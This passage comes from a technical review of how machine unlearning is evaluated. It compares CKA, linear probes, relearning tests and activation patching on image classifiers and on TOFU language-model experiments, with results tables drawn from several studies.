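| Pseudo-labelling | 0.869 | 0.750 | 37.3% |
| SCAR (similar to DUCK) | 0.661 | 0.740 | 38.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.822 | 0.669 | 34.5% |
| SCRUB | 0.618 | 0.331 | 5.3% |
| SalUn | 0.087 | 0.249 | 3.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.094 | 0.201 | 3.0% |
| Random labels | 0.056 | 0.178 | 4.6% |
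| Contrastive unlearning | 0.792 | 0.052 | 13.7% |

The network retrained without the bird-like classes lost almost half of its ability to tell bird species apart. The networks unlearned with DUCK and pseudo-labelling lost much less, so they still separate birds better than a network that never trained on the removed classes. Unlike CKA, the neighbour test shows the direction of this difference.

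The gap between unlearned and retrained models grows with the number of classes removed. With 300 bird-like classes removed, species accuracy fell to 14.0% in the retrained model but only to 32.7% with DUCK and 35.8% with pseudo-labelling. The gap grew because there was more to remove, as the methods closed about the same share of the CKA gap with 100 classes as with 300. DUCK closed 28% and 31% of it, and pseudo-labelling closed 17% and 18%.

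### Two ways to fail

The first four methods in the table left the network close to the original model, while the other five damaged it. With the bird-like classes removed, the damaged networks had far lower species accuracy than the retrained model, so they had lost abilities that a network can have without ever seeing those classes. Accuracy on the classes they were supposed to keep also collapsed, to 3.6% with gradient ascent and 3.5% with SCRUB.

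Both of these failures lower CKA with the retrained model, so that score alone can't distinguish them. CKA with the original model helps, because it is high for a model that has barely changed and low for one that is badly damaged. A test of what the activations can still be used for, such as the neighbour test, helps more.

Kim and colleagues blame the training objectives for both. Most methods reward a change in the model's answers, and the easiest way to change the answers is to adjust the head. To check this, they ran each method on the last layer alone. For several methods, unlearning the whole network gave similar activations to this and not much better accuracy. (Training only the last layer leaves the activations before it exactly as they were, so this is another way of finding that the models stayed near the original.)

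Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to unbounded objectives, such as those of gradient ascent and SCRUB, which can keep changing the network until it no longer works. Poor settings may also have contributed, since they tuned the methods on random classes and reused the settings for the bird-like ones, where SCRUB did far worse. But poor settings don't explain why some methods stayed near the original model on random classes. The tuning score included CKA with the retrained model, so it favored settings that increased resemblance, yet these methods still showed little.

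They repeated the random-class experiment with two newer architectures, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, and reported similar trends. Both the original and retrained models started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K. A high CKA with the retrained model did not guarantee forgetting. In ConvNeXt-T, fine-tuning on the retain set gave the highest CKA, 0.860, but the model still classified 79.4% of the forget-set pictures correctly. Pseudo-labelling reduced that accuracy to 1.5%, with a CKA of 0.839. In Swin-T, fine-tuning again gave the highest CKA, but the model forgot by far the least.

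### Ten retrained models and a control

What Kim and colleagues lack is a measure of how much retrained models differ from each other, and Yong and colleagues built their study around one. They removed one class from CIFAR-10, trained ten ResNet-18s on the other nine with different random seeds, and checked whether each unlearned model fell within the range of the ten. The audit works like this:

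1. Compute a score, such as forget-set CKA, for every pair of retrained models.
2. Draw a random sample from the ten models, with repeats allowed, and form an interval from the scores of its pairs.
3. Compare the model under test with the retrained models and note whether its score is outside the interval.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 samples. If the model is outside at least 95% of the time, the audit has detected a mismatch. At 5% or less it has found nothing, and anything in between is inconclusive.

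They did this for six scores: CKA on the forget set and on the retain set, the shift cosine on each, and forget-set CKA along the direction of retraining's shift and at right angles to it. As a control, they ran the same audit on an eleventh retrained model. It was clean on five scores and inconclusive on the sixth, the forget-set shift cosine, where it was outside 18% of the time. That is reassuring, but one control can't establish how often the audit would raise a false alarm.

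All seven unlearning methods failed on all six scores, with one partial exception. POUR-P was inconclusive on the two retain-set scores.

The table gives the main results. The last column shows linear-probe accuracy on the forgotten class, which Yong and colleagues measured by freezing each network and training a new head on all ten classes.

| Model | CKA, forget set | Shift cosine, forget set | Shift cosine, retain set | Probe accuracy, forgotten class |
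|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | – | – | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0.800 | 0.956 | 0.543 | 45.1% |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 0.849 | 0.064 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 0.816 | 0.401 | 83.4% |
| SSD | 0.603 | 0.884 | −0.336 | 70.2% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.925 | −0.280 | 46.0% |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.443 | 0.884 | −0.281 | 49.4% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0.767 | 0.278 | 74.7% |
| UNSIR | 0.017 | 0.703 | 0.144 | 54.2% |

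On the forget set, POUR-D closed 23% of the gap between the original model and the control, and SSD closed 10%. SCRUB and the three methods below it widened the gap.

Both kinds of failure appear again. UNSIR damaged the whole network, which classified only 27.6% of the retain set correctly. Amnesiac kept 97.9% accuracy and a CKA of 0.786 on the retain set, so the damage was almost entirely limited to the forgotten class, and a user of the model would probably not notice it.

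Yong and colleagues present these results as something that tests on outputs miss. Accuracy on the forget set does miss them, since it was almost zero for every method except Boundary Shrink, but this is less true of the paper's membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether a picture was in its training data. The attack scored 26.3% on the forget set for the control, 40.2% for SCRUB, 4.9% for SSD and 4.2% for Amnesiac. The paper treats lower scores as better, but the target is a model that never saw the pictures, so a score far below the control's is also a failure to match it. Comparing the scores with the control's would have shown that these unlearned models differed from it.

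### What the audit can and can't detect

Yong and colleagues point out that their audit can detect a mismatch with retraining but can't certify forgetting. A model that passes doesn't differ measurably from retrained ones on six scores, but it could still hold a detail too small to affect any of them.

A failed audit also needs careful interpretation. The paper describes the retrained models as trained from scratch, but according to an appendix, the CIFAR-10 networks all started from weights trained on CIFAR-100 for 30 epochs. CIFAR-100 has no aeroplanes, the class that the paper's plots show as forgotten, so the shared start probably taught the models little about the forget set directly. But it presumably made the retrained models more alike. The interval for forget-set CKA was only 0.777 to 0.836, and a ResNet-18 retrained from fresh random weights might well fall outside it. The audit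 therefore tests whether a model matches retraining from this particular start. The size of a mismatch is more informative than the verdict, since a CKA of 0.087 is a serious departure whatever the starting weights, while 0.630 might not be.

The same broad pattern appeared with CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer. Each of those comparisons used a single retrained model, so they are illustrations rather than audits. Some methods also failed even when judged by accuracy. SCRUB reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% on CIFAR-10, but left it at 67.8% in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100.

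### The right move, the wrong arrangement

SCRUB has the highest shift cosine on the forget set of any method, 0.925, and in a separate comparison with one retrained model, its shift was only 7% longer than retraining's. Yet its forget-set CKA is lower than the original model's. Forget-set CKA ignores a shift of the whole class, so SCRUB apparently moved the class to roughly where retraining does but made the arrangement of examples within it less like retraining's.

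On the retain set, where retraining presumably changes little, SCRUB moved the average activation 4.6 times as far as retraining did, and SSD moved it 2.6 times as far. Both moved it in a direction partly opposite to retraining.

Yong and colleagues emphasize this asymmetry between good alignment on the forget set and poor alignment on the retain set, but the control also shows it, with cosines of 0.956 and 0.543. If leaving out a class barely moves the average for the other classes, much of the direction of that movement will be random and will differ even between two retrained models. The gap between POUR-P's two cosines is 0.415, almost the same as the control's 0.413. The asymmetry alone is therefore not a sign of failure, though a clearly negative cosine is.

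The similarity scores along retraining's direction and at right angles to it help separate the two kinds of failure. A single direction might give a low CKA for any pair of models, so Yong and colleagues compared it with 100 random directions and with the 45 directions that lead from one retrained model to another. For the original and both versions of POUR, similarity with retraining was unusually low along retraining's direction and unusually high at right angles to it. The POUR models therefore still differ from retraining along the same direction as the original does, which suggests that their unlearning is incomplete. Amnesiac and UNSIR scored below 0.1 both along the direction and at right angles to it, as one would expect from general disruption. The results for SSD and SCRUB were less clear.

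### Probes and relearning disagree with CKA

The linear probe ranks the methods very differently from CKA. By the probe, SCRUB is almost indistinguishable from retraining, at 46.0% against 45.1%. POUR-P, which is second best by CKA, is the worst by the probe, at 83.4%.

The probe tests whether a new head can tell aeroplanes from the other nine classes, while forget-set CKA compares how the aeroplanes are arranged among themselves. A network can match the retrained model on one measure but not the other, and SCRUB and POUR-P each seem to have matched it on a different one.

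A third way to rank the models is by how quickly they relearn the forgotten class. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on five pictures of that class and counted the epochs each one needed to recognise at least 90% of new pictures of it.

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
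| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D relearned the class well before the retrained models did and remained useful, which suggests that they had kept some information about it. SCRUB recognised the aeroplanes after only four or five epochs, but judging by the last column, this was presumably because it labelled every picture an aeroplane.

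Amnesiac never reached the relearning target, even though the probe could identify the class from its activations with 75% accuracy. POUR-D, the closest to the retrained models by CKA, relearned fastest of the models that still worked. Three runs per method are too few to rely on the details, but in this experiment a higher CKA with retrained models clearly didn't mean slower relearning.

### Forgetting in the head

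The probe results are easy to explain if unlearning mainly changes the head. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) explain how this happens, starting from neural collapse, a pattern that emerges late in training. A classifier's activations for each class cluster around their average, the class averages spread out at equal angles, and the head's weight vector for each class comes to align with that class's average.

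After unlearning, Gao and colleagues found, the weight vectors for the retained classes still pointed at their averages, but the vector for the forgotten class had swung away. They call this feature-classifier misalignment. For gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, they also prove what the best head would be if the activations stayed fixed and had collapsed perfectly. Let $\mu_k$ be the average activation of the forgotten class. The new weight vector is

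$$w_k=-(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k,\qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

so it points in exactly the opposite direction. If $\mu_k$ has length 1 and $\gamma=0.2$, a typical picture of the class gets a score of $-0.8$ for its own label. The head never chooses that label, although the pictures are as tightly bunched as before.

Training only the head is enough to pass the usual tests. On CIFAR-10, training a whole ResNet-18 on random labels for one class reduced accuracy on that class to 0%, with 92.9% accuracy on the others. Training only the head in the same way gave 0% and 93.4%. These accuracies can't show whether the layers below the head have changed.

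Gao and colleagues also ran linear probes. After one CIFAR-10 class had been removed, the probe recognised it with 92.5% accuracy in the random-label model, 74.8% in the SCRUB model and 77.4% in the retrained model. The retrained model's accuracy is high because features learned from nine classes are good enough to recognise a tenth. Probe accuracy therefore suggests leftover information only when it exceeds the retrained model's, as it does in the random-label model but not in the SCRUB model.

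With one CIFAR-100 class removed, the probe scored higher on the retrained model (85.2%) than on the original (75.0%), and every unlearning method scored below the retrained model. Larger forget sets reversed this order. With 20 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes removed, the probe scored 30.4% on the retrained model and between 54.7% and 63.8% on the unlearned ones. This fits the results of Kim and colleagues with related classes: the more classes are removed, the less a retrained network can compensate using those that remain.

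Probe scores also aren't directly comparable between papers. For a ResNet-18 retrained without one CIFAR-10 class, Gao and colleagues report 77.4%, while Yong and colleagues report 45.1%. Yong and colleagues started from CIFAR-100 weights and trained the probe for only ten epochs at a low learning rate, which may account for much of the difference.

Gao and colleagues fix each of the head's weight vectors to the average activation of its class, so that a method can lower its score on the forget set only by changing the activations. With UNSIR, this cut probe accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, aeroplanes, to 31.2%, far below the retrained model's 77.4%. They count this as an improvement on retraining. It may be one if the goal is a model that recognises aeroplanes poorly, but it overshoots if the goal is to match a model that never saw them. Another drawback is that the model's own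 head still recognised 12.9% of the forgotten class with UNSIR and 80.7% with random labels.

A related measure counts information instead of accuracy. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, propose the Information Difference Index. It estimates the mutual information between a network's intermediate activations $Z$ and a label $Y$ that marks whether a picture belongs to the forget set:

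$$I(Z;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the activations are known, and $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If half of the pictures are from the forget set, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Activations that fully determine the label carry the full bit, and activations that always leave a 10% chance of guessing it wrong carry about 0.53 bits.

As the probes show, a retrained model's activations also carry such information, so the index uses the retrained model as its baseline. Like the probe, the index shows whether a model carries too much information or too little, and it doesn't depend on which components have the most variance. It also measures layers before the last, where a change to the head can't improve the result. But it only measures information about the chosen label, so a network could carry the right amount of information about which pictures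 are aeroplanes and still retain details of individual ones.

### Methods that edit the activations

If most methods fall short because they train on answers, methods that target activations should do better. *POUR* and Kwon and colleagues' work on AI engrams both target activations, and both use formulas instead of the long training that other methods need.

POUR-P takes the head's weight vector $w$ for the forgotten class and deletes the part of each activation $z$ that lies along it:

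$$z'=z-\frac{w^\top z}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

POUR-D then trains the layers themselves to produce $z'$ for the forget-set pictures.

The justification again relies on the geometry of neural collapse. Suppose three classes have averages at $(0,1)$, $(0.87,-0.5)$ and $(-0.87,-0.5)$, which are 120 degrees apart. Deleting the direction of the first leaves the other two at $(0.87,0)$ and $(-0.87,0)$, which are opposite each other and so as far apart in angle as possible. A network trained on those two classes alone would ideally arrange them the same way. *POUR* proves this for any number of classes, but its proof of a match with retraining covers only the retained classes, not the forgotten class's move to the origin.

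Neither version of POUR uses a retrained model or optimises CKA, so the CKA results are a fair test. On CIFAR-10, the original ResNet-18 had a forget-set CKA of 0.26 with the retrained one. POUR-D reached 0.31, the best of the six methods that use only the forget set, but this is only 7% of the way from 0.26 to 1. Fine-tuning on the retain set, a simple baseline, reached 0.63.

That is half of the distance, and the closest any of these CIFAR-10 experiments came to retraining. This makes sense, since retraining also consists of training on the retain set. But fine-tuning isn't dependable. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, it left accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class at 47.7%, so a lot depends on how long and how hard one trains.

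On CIFAR-100, POUR-D ended up slightly less similar to the retrained model (0.57) than the original was (0.60). The paper's combined score, which also counts the retain set, was also higher for the original (0.68) than for POUR-D (0.65). When *POUR* instead scores the CIFAR-10 models by their distance from the original, POUR-D gets 0.85 and the retrained model 0.84, so by this measure POUR-D does about as well as retraining.

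This outcome is unsurprising because POUR-D is trained to match the original model's activation with one direction removed. The better it matches that target, the more of the original it keeps.

The move to the origin may also explain why the probe of Yong and colleagues identified the forgotten class so easily from POUR-P. If the nine remaining classes sit at distance 1 from the origin, a new head could score a picture for each of them by taking the dot product with that class's direction, and always score "aeroplane" at 0.5. A ship would then score 1 as a ship, more than the 0.5 for "aeroplane". An aeroplane at the origin would score 0 for every other class, so the head would choose "aeroplane". A retrained network would probably scatter its aeroplanes among the birds and ships, which would make them harder to pick out.

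Kwon and colleagues edit the weights of every layer. They look for the part of a layer's weights $W$, the "engram", that produces its response to the forget set and does as little as possible on other inputs. Let $X^+$ be the layer's inputs for the forget set and $X^-$ its inputs for the rest. If one treats the weights before training as zero, as they do, the engram $W^+$ should make

$$\|(W^+-W)X^+\|^2+\|W^+X^-\|^2$$

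as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W^+=W\,\Sigma^+(\Sigma^++\Sigma^-)^{\dagger},$$

where $\Sigma^+=X^+X^{+\top}$, $\Sigma^-=X^-X^{-\top}$ and $\dagger$ marks a (pseudo-)inverse. Unlearning replaces $W$ with $W-\alpha W^+$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose a layer has two input directions. Cat pictures have a total squared activation of 9 along the first and 2 along the second, and all other pictures have 1 and 18. Cat pictures then account for 90% of the squared activation along the first direction and 10% along the second. With $\alpha=1$, the edited layer keeps 10% of its response to the first direction and 90% to the second. With $\alpha=0.5$, it keeps 55% and 95%.

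Computing the engram for each class takes only one pass through the data. Engrams are additive, so a tester who has computed them for CIFAR-10's ten classes can remove any combination of classes by subtracting their engrams. In a ResNet-18, subtracting one class's engram lowered accuracy on that class and largely preserved accuracy on the others.

This may bring the activations closer to a retrained model's than head-based methods do, because it mainly weakens the directions that belong to cats and spares the ones cats share with dogs, which a network trained without cats would also need. But the formula is designed to reproduce a blank network's response to cats, whereas a retrained network would respond to a cat somewhat as it does to a dog. Subtraction also can't create the new features that retraining sometimes develops.

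How closely an unlearned model resembles a retrained one depends on the strength $\alpha$. A small value leaves the model near the original and too large a value risks damaging it, so similarity to a retrained model peaks somewhere in between. Finding that peak requires a retrained model, which a developer who uses unlearning because retraining is too expensive won't have. If a tester chooses $\alpha$ this way, the final comparison should use other retrained models, from seeds not used in that choice.

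## Do unlearned language models resemble models that never saw the data?

The small amount of direct evidence suggests that unlearned language models only partly resemble models that never saw the data. On TOFU, where retraining is feasible, one test found that seven of eight methods, at their best settings, bring the model between half and nine-tenths of the way to resembling the retrained one. Where retraining takes too much compute, researchers compare the unlearned model with the original. That comparison shows whether unlearning preserved or damaged the activations, but not whether they resemble those of a model that never saw the forget set.

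### Comparisons with the original model

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* could not easily have used a model retrained without the forget set as the reference in its main experiments. The forget sets were arXiv abstracts and GitHub code for the language model Yi-6B, and mathematics problems for Qwen-2.5-7B. The models presumably learned this material in pretraining, so retraining them without it would have meant repeating the pretraining.

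The study applied unlearning either once or up to 100 times in a row, with a new forget set each time. It then tried relearning, a brief round of fine-tuning on no more data than the forget set contained. It calls forgetting catastrophic if accuracy collapses on the retain set as well as the forget set, and reversible if relearning brings forget-set accuracy back. That gives four regimes, shown here with examples from Yi-6B, which started at 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set:

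| Regime | Example | Forget set | Retain set | Forget set after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, not catastrophic | Gradient ascent (GA) with a penalty for changing retain-set predictions, one request | 71.0% | 58.5% | about 77% |
| Reversible, catastrophic | GA, 100 requests, low learning rate | 9.1% | 6.2% | 80.0% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | GA, 100 requests, high learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
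| Irreversible, not catastrophic | GradDiff limited to the most influential weights, 50 requests | 37.8% | 55.9% | 46.9% |

The last row describes the most desirable outcome, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Relearning in that experiment used only retain-set data. In the main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, so the forgetting may have appeared "irreversible" only because the relearning was too weak.

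At the high learning rate, relearning may instead damage the model. The paper's example of mild, easily reversed forgetting is NPO after six requests, which lowered forget-set accuracy to 71.6%. After relearning, forget-set accuracy was 71.2%, and accuracy on school mathematics had fallen from 24.7% to 2.0%. If relearning caused this damage, a model's failure to recover at that learning rate is poor evidence that unlearning destroyed the information.

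After a single request, CKA between the unlearned and original models stayed near 1 in every layer, although even the mildest GA setting cut forget-set accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. After 100 requests at the high learning rate, GA's CKA with the original dropped close to zero in most layers and did not recover, while NPO's stayed considerably higher. *One Modality to Forget Them All* also reports stable activations despite changed outputs in LLaVA, a vision-language model. LLaVA's responses to one kind of input changed almost completely, while its CKA with the base model stayed at 0.95.

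Leaving some abstracts and code files out of Yi-6B's pretraining would presumably still produce a model with a CKA near 1 to the original, so a score near 1 doesn't prove that the knowledge is still in an unlearned model. A score near zero doesn't show that the knowledge is gone either, since a model that had never seen those documents would still have normal activations for English and Python.

The study's summary measure, the mean PCA distance, has the same limitation. For GA with 100 requests, the distance from the original model was about 10 and 12 at the two lower learning rates, and 133 at the highest. Relearning reduced the two smaller distances to about 2 and 1, but the largest only to 105. The paper concludes that a large distance before relearning predicts poor recovery, which holds for these GA runs but not across methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one GA model at a distance of 2.56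 recovered to 77.2% accuracy, while an NPO model at a distance of only 1.26 recovered to 43.6%.

The study also ran GA on TOFU, where retraining a model would have taken little compute, but it reported only distances from the original model, which were 0.51, 2.41 and 11.96 at three learning rates. Retraining without the forgotten authors would also move the activations, and until someone measures how far, nobody can tell whether a distance of 2.41 is too small or too large.

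Even the relearning results need a never-exposed model to interpret them. In one experiment, 100 rounds of GA had reduced Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy to zero. The study then fine-tuned it on different kinds of data:

| Relearning data, as a share of the forget set's size | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
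| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Some of the 65.7% in the last row may reflect knowledge that survived in the weights, since unrelated text can't teach a model what a particular abstract contains. But accuracy here presumably means the share of next tokens predicted correctly, and anyone who knows English and has read a few scientific papers can guess many of the words in an unfamiliar abstract. GA had wrecked the model's general command of language, and fine-tuning on any ordinary text would repair it. If a Yi-6B that had never seen the abstracts also predicted 65% of the tokens, this general ability would be enough to explain the score.

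The same doubt applies to the experiments with Qwen, which measured forgetting by scores on mathematics benchmarks. Six rounds of GA at the lowest learning rate reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 80.1% to zero, and relearning raised it to 83.2%. NPO at a slightly higher learning rate increased accuracy on MATH, a harder benchmark, from 9.0% to 24.1%. Whatever the cause, the MATH score was not measuring how well the model remembered its training problems.

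Other attempts to recover the forgotten material failed once GA had brought accuracy to zero. Rounding the weights to four bits, rephrasing the questions, adding a jailbreak prefix and giving five worked examples all left accuracy at 0.03% or less. The paper therefore treats relearning as the most dependable probe. That holds for models this badly damaged, but attacks that need no further training may also work when an unlearning method leaves the model usable.

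### Copying activations from the unlearned model

Lee and colleagues do use a retrained model. The first stage of their test, described earlier, measures how much less likely the correct answer becomes when the original model receives the retrained model's activations at one layer. The second stage repeats this with the unlearned model's activations. If unlearning removed the fact from that layer, these activations should lower the answer's probability as much as the retrained model's do. If the fact is still there, the probability should hardly change, because the original model can still use the fact from the copied activations.

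Suppose the fact takes up $T$ tokens, and the original model gives the $t$-th of them a log-probability of $s_t$. Let $s_t^{m,l}$ be the log-probability after the original has received model $m$'s activations at layer $l$. The average drop is

$$\Delta_l^{m}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(s_t-s_t^{m,l}\bigr).$$

The score for one question is then

$$\frac{\sum_{l\in K}\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}\;\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}/\Delta_l^{\text{ret}},\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_{l\in K}\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}},$$

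where $K$ contains the layers at which the retrained model's activations cause a drop of more than 0.05. Averaging over the questions gives the Unlearning Depth Score. It is 0 if the unlearned model's activations convey the facts as well as the original's own, and 1 if they convey no more than the retrained model's.

The next table covers the answer "historical fiction" again and adds results for a Llama-3.2-1B unlearned with IdkDPO, one of the "I don't know" methods. The last column shows results from the logit lens, a simpler technique that feeds a middle layer's activations directly into the original model's prediction head.

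| Layer | Drop with retrained activations | Drop with unlearned activations | Share removed (patching) | Share removed (logit lens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At layer 15, the retrained model's activations make each token of the answer about 5.5 times less likely ($e^{1.713}$), compared with only 1.5 times for the unlearned model's activations. Across all layers, the patching score is 0.209, so by this test IdkDPO removed about a fifth of what it should have.

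The logit lens gives 0.801 for the same answer. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to unlearning having rotated or distorted the middle layers' activations. The prediction head can't decode the altered activations directly, but the layers in between can still convert them into a form it can decode. The two techniques agree at layer 15, the last layer, because no layers remain to do this conversion.

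To check the score at three model sizes, Lee and colleagues treated models with known training data as if they were unlearned. Each had missed a different share of the 20 forgotten authors:

| Forgotten authors missing from training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 2 of 20 | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

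The top and bottom rows had to come out this way. In the top row, the original model receives its own activations, so nothing changes except for rounding. In the bottom row, the retrained model is compared with itself. Only the two middle rows are evidence, and their scores are close to the 0.10 and 0.50 that a perfect measure would give. Scores fall slightly as models grow, which Lee and colleagues attribute to larger models' activations shifting less when a little training data changes.

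### Sixty models with known exposure

A harder test is whether a score separates models trained on the forget set from models that weren't. Lee and colleagues compared 20 measures on 30 models of each kind, all based on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each measure, they report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen never-exposed model gets a higher forgetting score than a randomly chosen exposed one, so guessing would give 0.5.

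They also tested how each measure responds to disturbances in 150 unlearned models, made with eight methods at various settings. The two disturbances were rounding the weights to four bits and relearning the forget set for one epoch. The results for five of the measures are below. Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight, and the truth ratio is TOFU's own comparison of right and wrong answers.

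| Measure | Telling exposed from unexposed | Stability under rounding | Stability under relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

Thirty models of each kind form 900 pairs. Patching ranks about 874 of them correctly, and CKA about 583. The truth ratio does nearly as well as patching, even though it needs only the model's answers. This is partly because none of these 60 models had learned to hide anything. A method trained to change the answers could make the truth ratio misleading much more easily.

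### What CKA's low scores mean

The 0.013 looks damning, but it probably reflects the definition of stability more than CKA. Let $u$ be the change in the unlearned model's score after relearning and $r$ the change in the retrained model's score after the same training. Stability is

$$R=1-\frac{|u-r|}{|u|+|r|}.$$

If both scores change by 0.2, $R$ is 1. If one changes by 0.1 and the other by 0.2, $R$ is 0.67. If only one changes, or if they change in opposite directions, $R$ is 0, however small the changes are. So a measure that stays steady for the unlearned model fails the test, because $R$ is high only when the score changes about as much as it does for the retrained model.

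The layer-weighted CKA score is poorly suited to that. The retrained model is its own reference, so it scores a perfect 1 before relearning, and training it on the forget set can only lower its score. Many unlearned models probably start near 0, since the formula gives 0 to any layer that resembles the retrained model less than the original did. Suppose relearning lowers an unlearned model's score from 0.02 to 0.01 and the retrained model's from 1 to 0.5. Then $R$ is 0.04, although the unlearned model's score has fallen by only 0.01.

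Lee and colleagues instead blame CKA itself, arguing that even brief fine-tuning shifts the overall geometry of the activations. That may be part of the reason, but a score that stayed near the bottom of its range would also explain why CKA is the most stable of all 20 measures under rounding. The comparison is also uneven because, for each measure, they counted only the models that the measure itself classed as unlearned, so CKA and patching were not necessarily tested on the same models.

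The 0.648 is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on $R$, but the formula may distort it too. Suppose the original model has a CKA of 0.95 with the retrained model at some layer, while a never-exposed model with a slightly different recipe has 0.93 and an exposed one has 0.90. Plain CKA would rank the last two correctly, but the formula gives both 0.

However, the logit-lens score weights and clips the layers in much the same way and still reaches 0.927, so this aggregation doesn't always ruin a score. But it may hurt CKA more. When a model's activations differ from the retrained model's for an irrelevant reason, the answer tends to become harder to decode with the logit lens, which counts as more forgetting and is clipped at the upper limit, whereas CKA falls, which counts as less forgetting and is clipped at the lower limit.

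CKA can also miss small changes, whichever formula is used, because it compares the arrangement of all the inputs at once and the largest components dominate. Learning about 20 invented authors changes a model's representations only slightly, and differences in training recipe could easily outweigh that change. Patching tests one fact at a time, at the tokens where it appears.

Problems with CKA itself most likely explain most of the 0.648 but little of the 0.013. Running the 60 models again with unclipped CKA would settle much of this. It would also take little time, since the existing CKA score takes 2.4 seconds per model at this size, compared with 19.1 seconds for patching. Adding a second retrained model as a reference would show how much of the problem comes from chance differences between training runs.

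### How far eight methods got

A depth score of 0.77 best separates exposed from never-exposed models. Some never-exposed models therefore score well below 1, and an unlearned model at 0.8 may be about as close to the retrained model as a second retrained model would be. The next table gives the best version of each method. Lee and colleagues chose these versions by their answers, general usefulness and resistance to membership inference (attacks that try to identify training data), without looking at the depth score. In the last column, 1 means that these attacks do as well as they do on the retrained model.

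| Method | Depth score | Match with retraining under membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.871 | 0.091 |
| AltPO | 0.816 | 0.952 |
| SimNPO | 0.739 | 0.816 |
| IdkDPO | 0.686 | 0.757 |
| RMU | 0.667 | 0.711 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| GradDiff | 0.515 | 0.789 |
| IdkNLL | 0.251 | 0.000 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO exceed 0.77. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own earlier predictions with the correct token's score reduced, but its outputs are very different from the retrained model's. AltPO trains the model to prefer a plausible invented answer to the real one, and it does well on both measures. This makes sense, because a model that never saw the authors would also invent a plausible answer.

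Settings matter as much as the choice of method. When Lee and colleagues also used the depth score to select models, the best NPO model was one trained at a higher learning rate. Its depth score was about 0.82, which was 0.199 higher than that of the model selected without the score. So a developer who tunes a method only by the model's answers may miss a version that removes considerably more.

Scores also vary widely around the average, depending on the type of question. For one IdkNLL model with an overall score of 0.076, yes-or-no questions scored 0.624, while questions about names, book titles and other facts each scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a negation of "yes" and so changes deeper layers, but is unrelated in meaning to a book title. A simpler explanation may be the position of the fact in the answer. For a yes-or-no question, the fact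 is the first word, which is where IdkNLL trains the model to start refusing. For the other questions, the test supplies the opening words of the correct answer ("The author's full name is"), so the model is already past the point where it learned to refuse.

A high depth score means that the original model can't recover the fact from the copied activations, not that the unlearned model resembles the retrained one. Random numbers in place of those activations would also prevent recovery, and because of the clipping they would score a perfect 1. The retrained model mainly sets the scale. When Lee and colleagues left it out and ranked the 150 models by the second stage alone, the order was almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.994). This result helps developers who have no retrained model, but it also confirms that the score measures missing information rather than resemblance.

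The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one benchmark, mostly with a one-billion-parameter model, and from facts that take a few words to state. Lee and colleagues leave open how the score would work for long answers or multi-step reasoning. The models also learned about TOFU's fictional authors through a short round of fine-tuning. Knowledge that appears thousands of times in pretraining data may be stored differently and be harder to remove.

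### A recipient that never saw the answer

Lee and colleagues patch activations into the original model, which already encodes the fact, and replace only those at the positions that predict it. The model's later layers can therefore still attend to the question and retrieve the fact. A small drop in probability after patching an early layer may mean that the copied activations contain the fact, or that later layers retrieved it without them.

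In the *TULIP* experiments, Kim and colleagues avoid this by copying a single activation from the original model into a model that never saw the facts. This model went from getting 61% of the forgotten answers' tokens right to getting 100%, and the gain must come from the copied activation. The result also shows that later layers can turn an activation into the right word without having learned the fact. Kim and colleagues conclude that unlearning should change the layers where the answer forms and leave the later ones unchanged.

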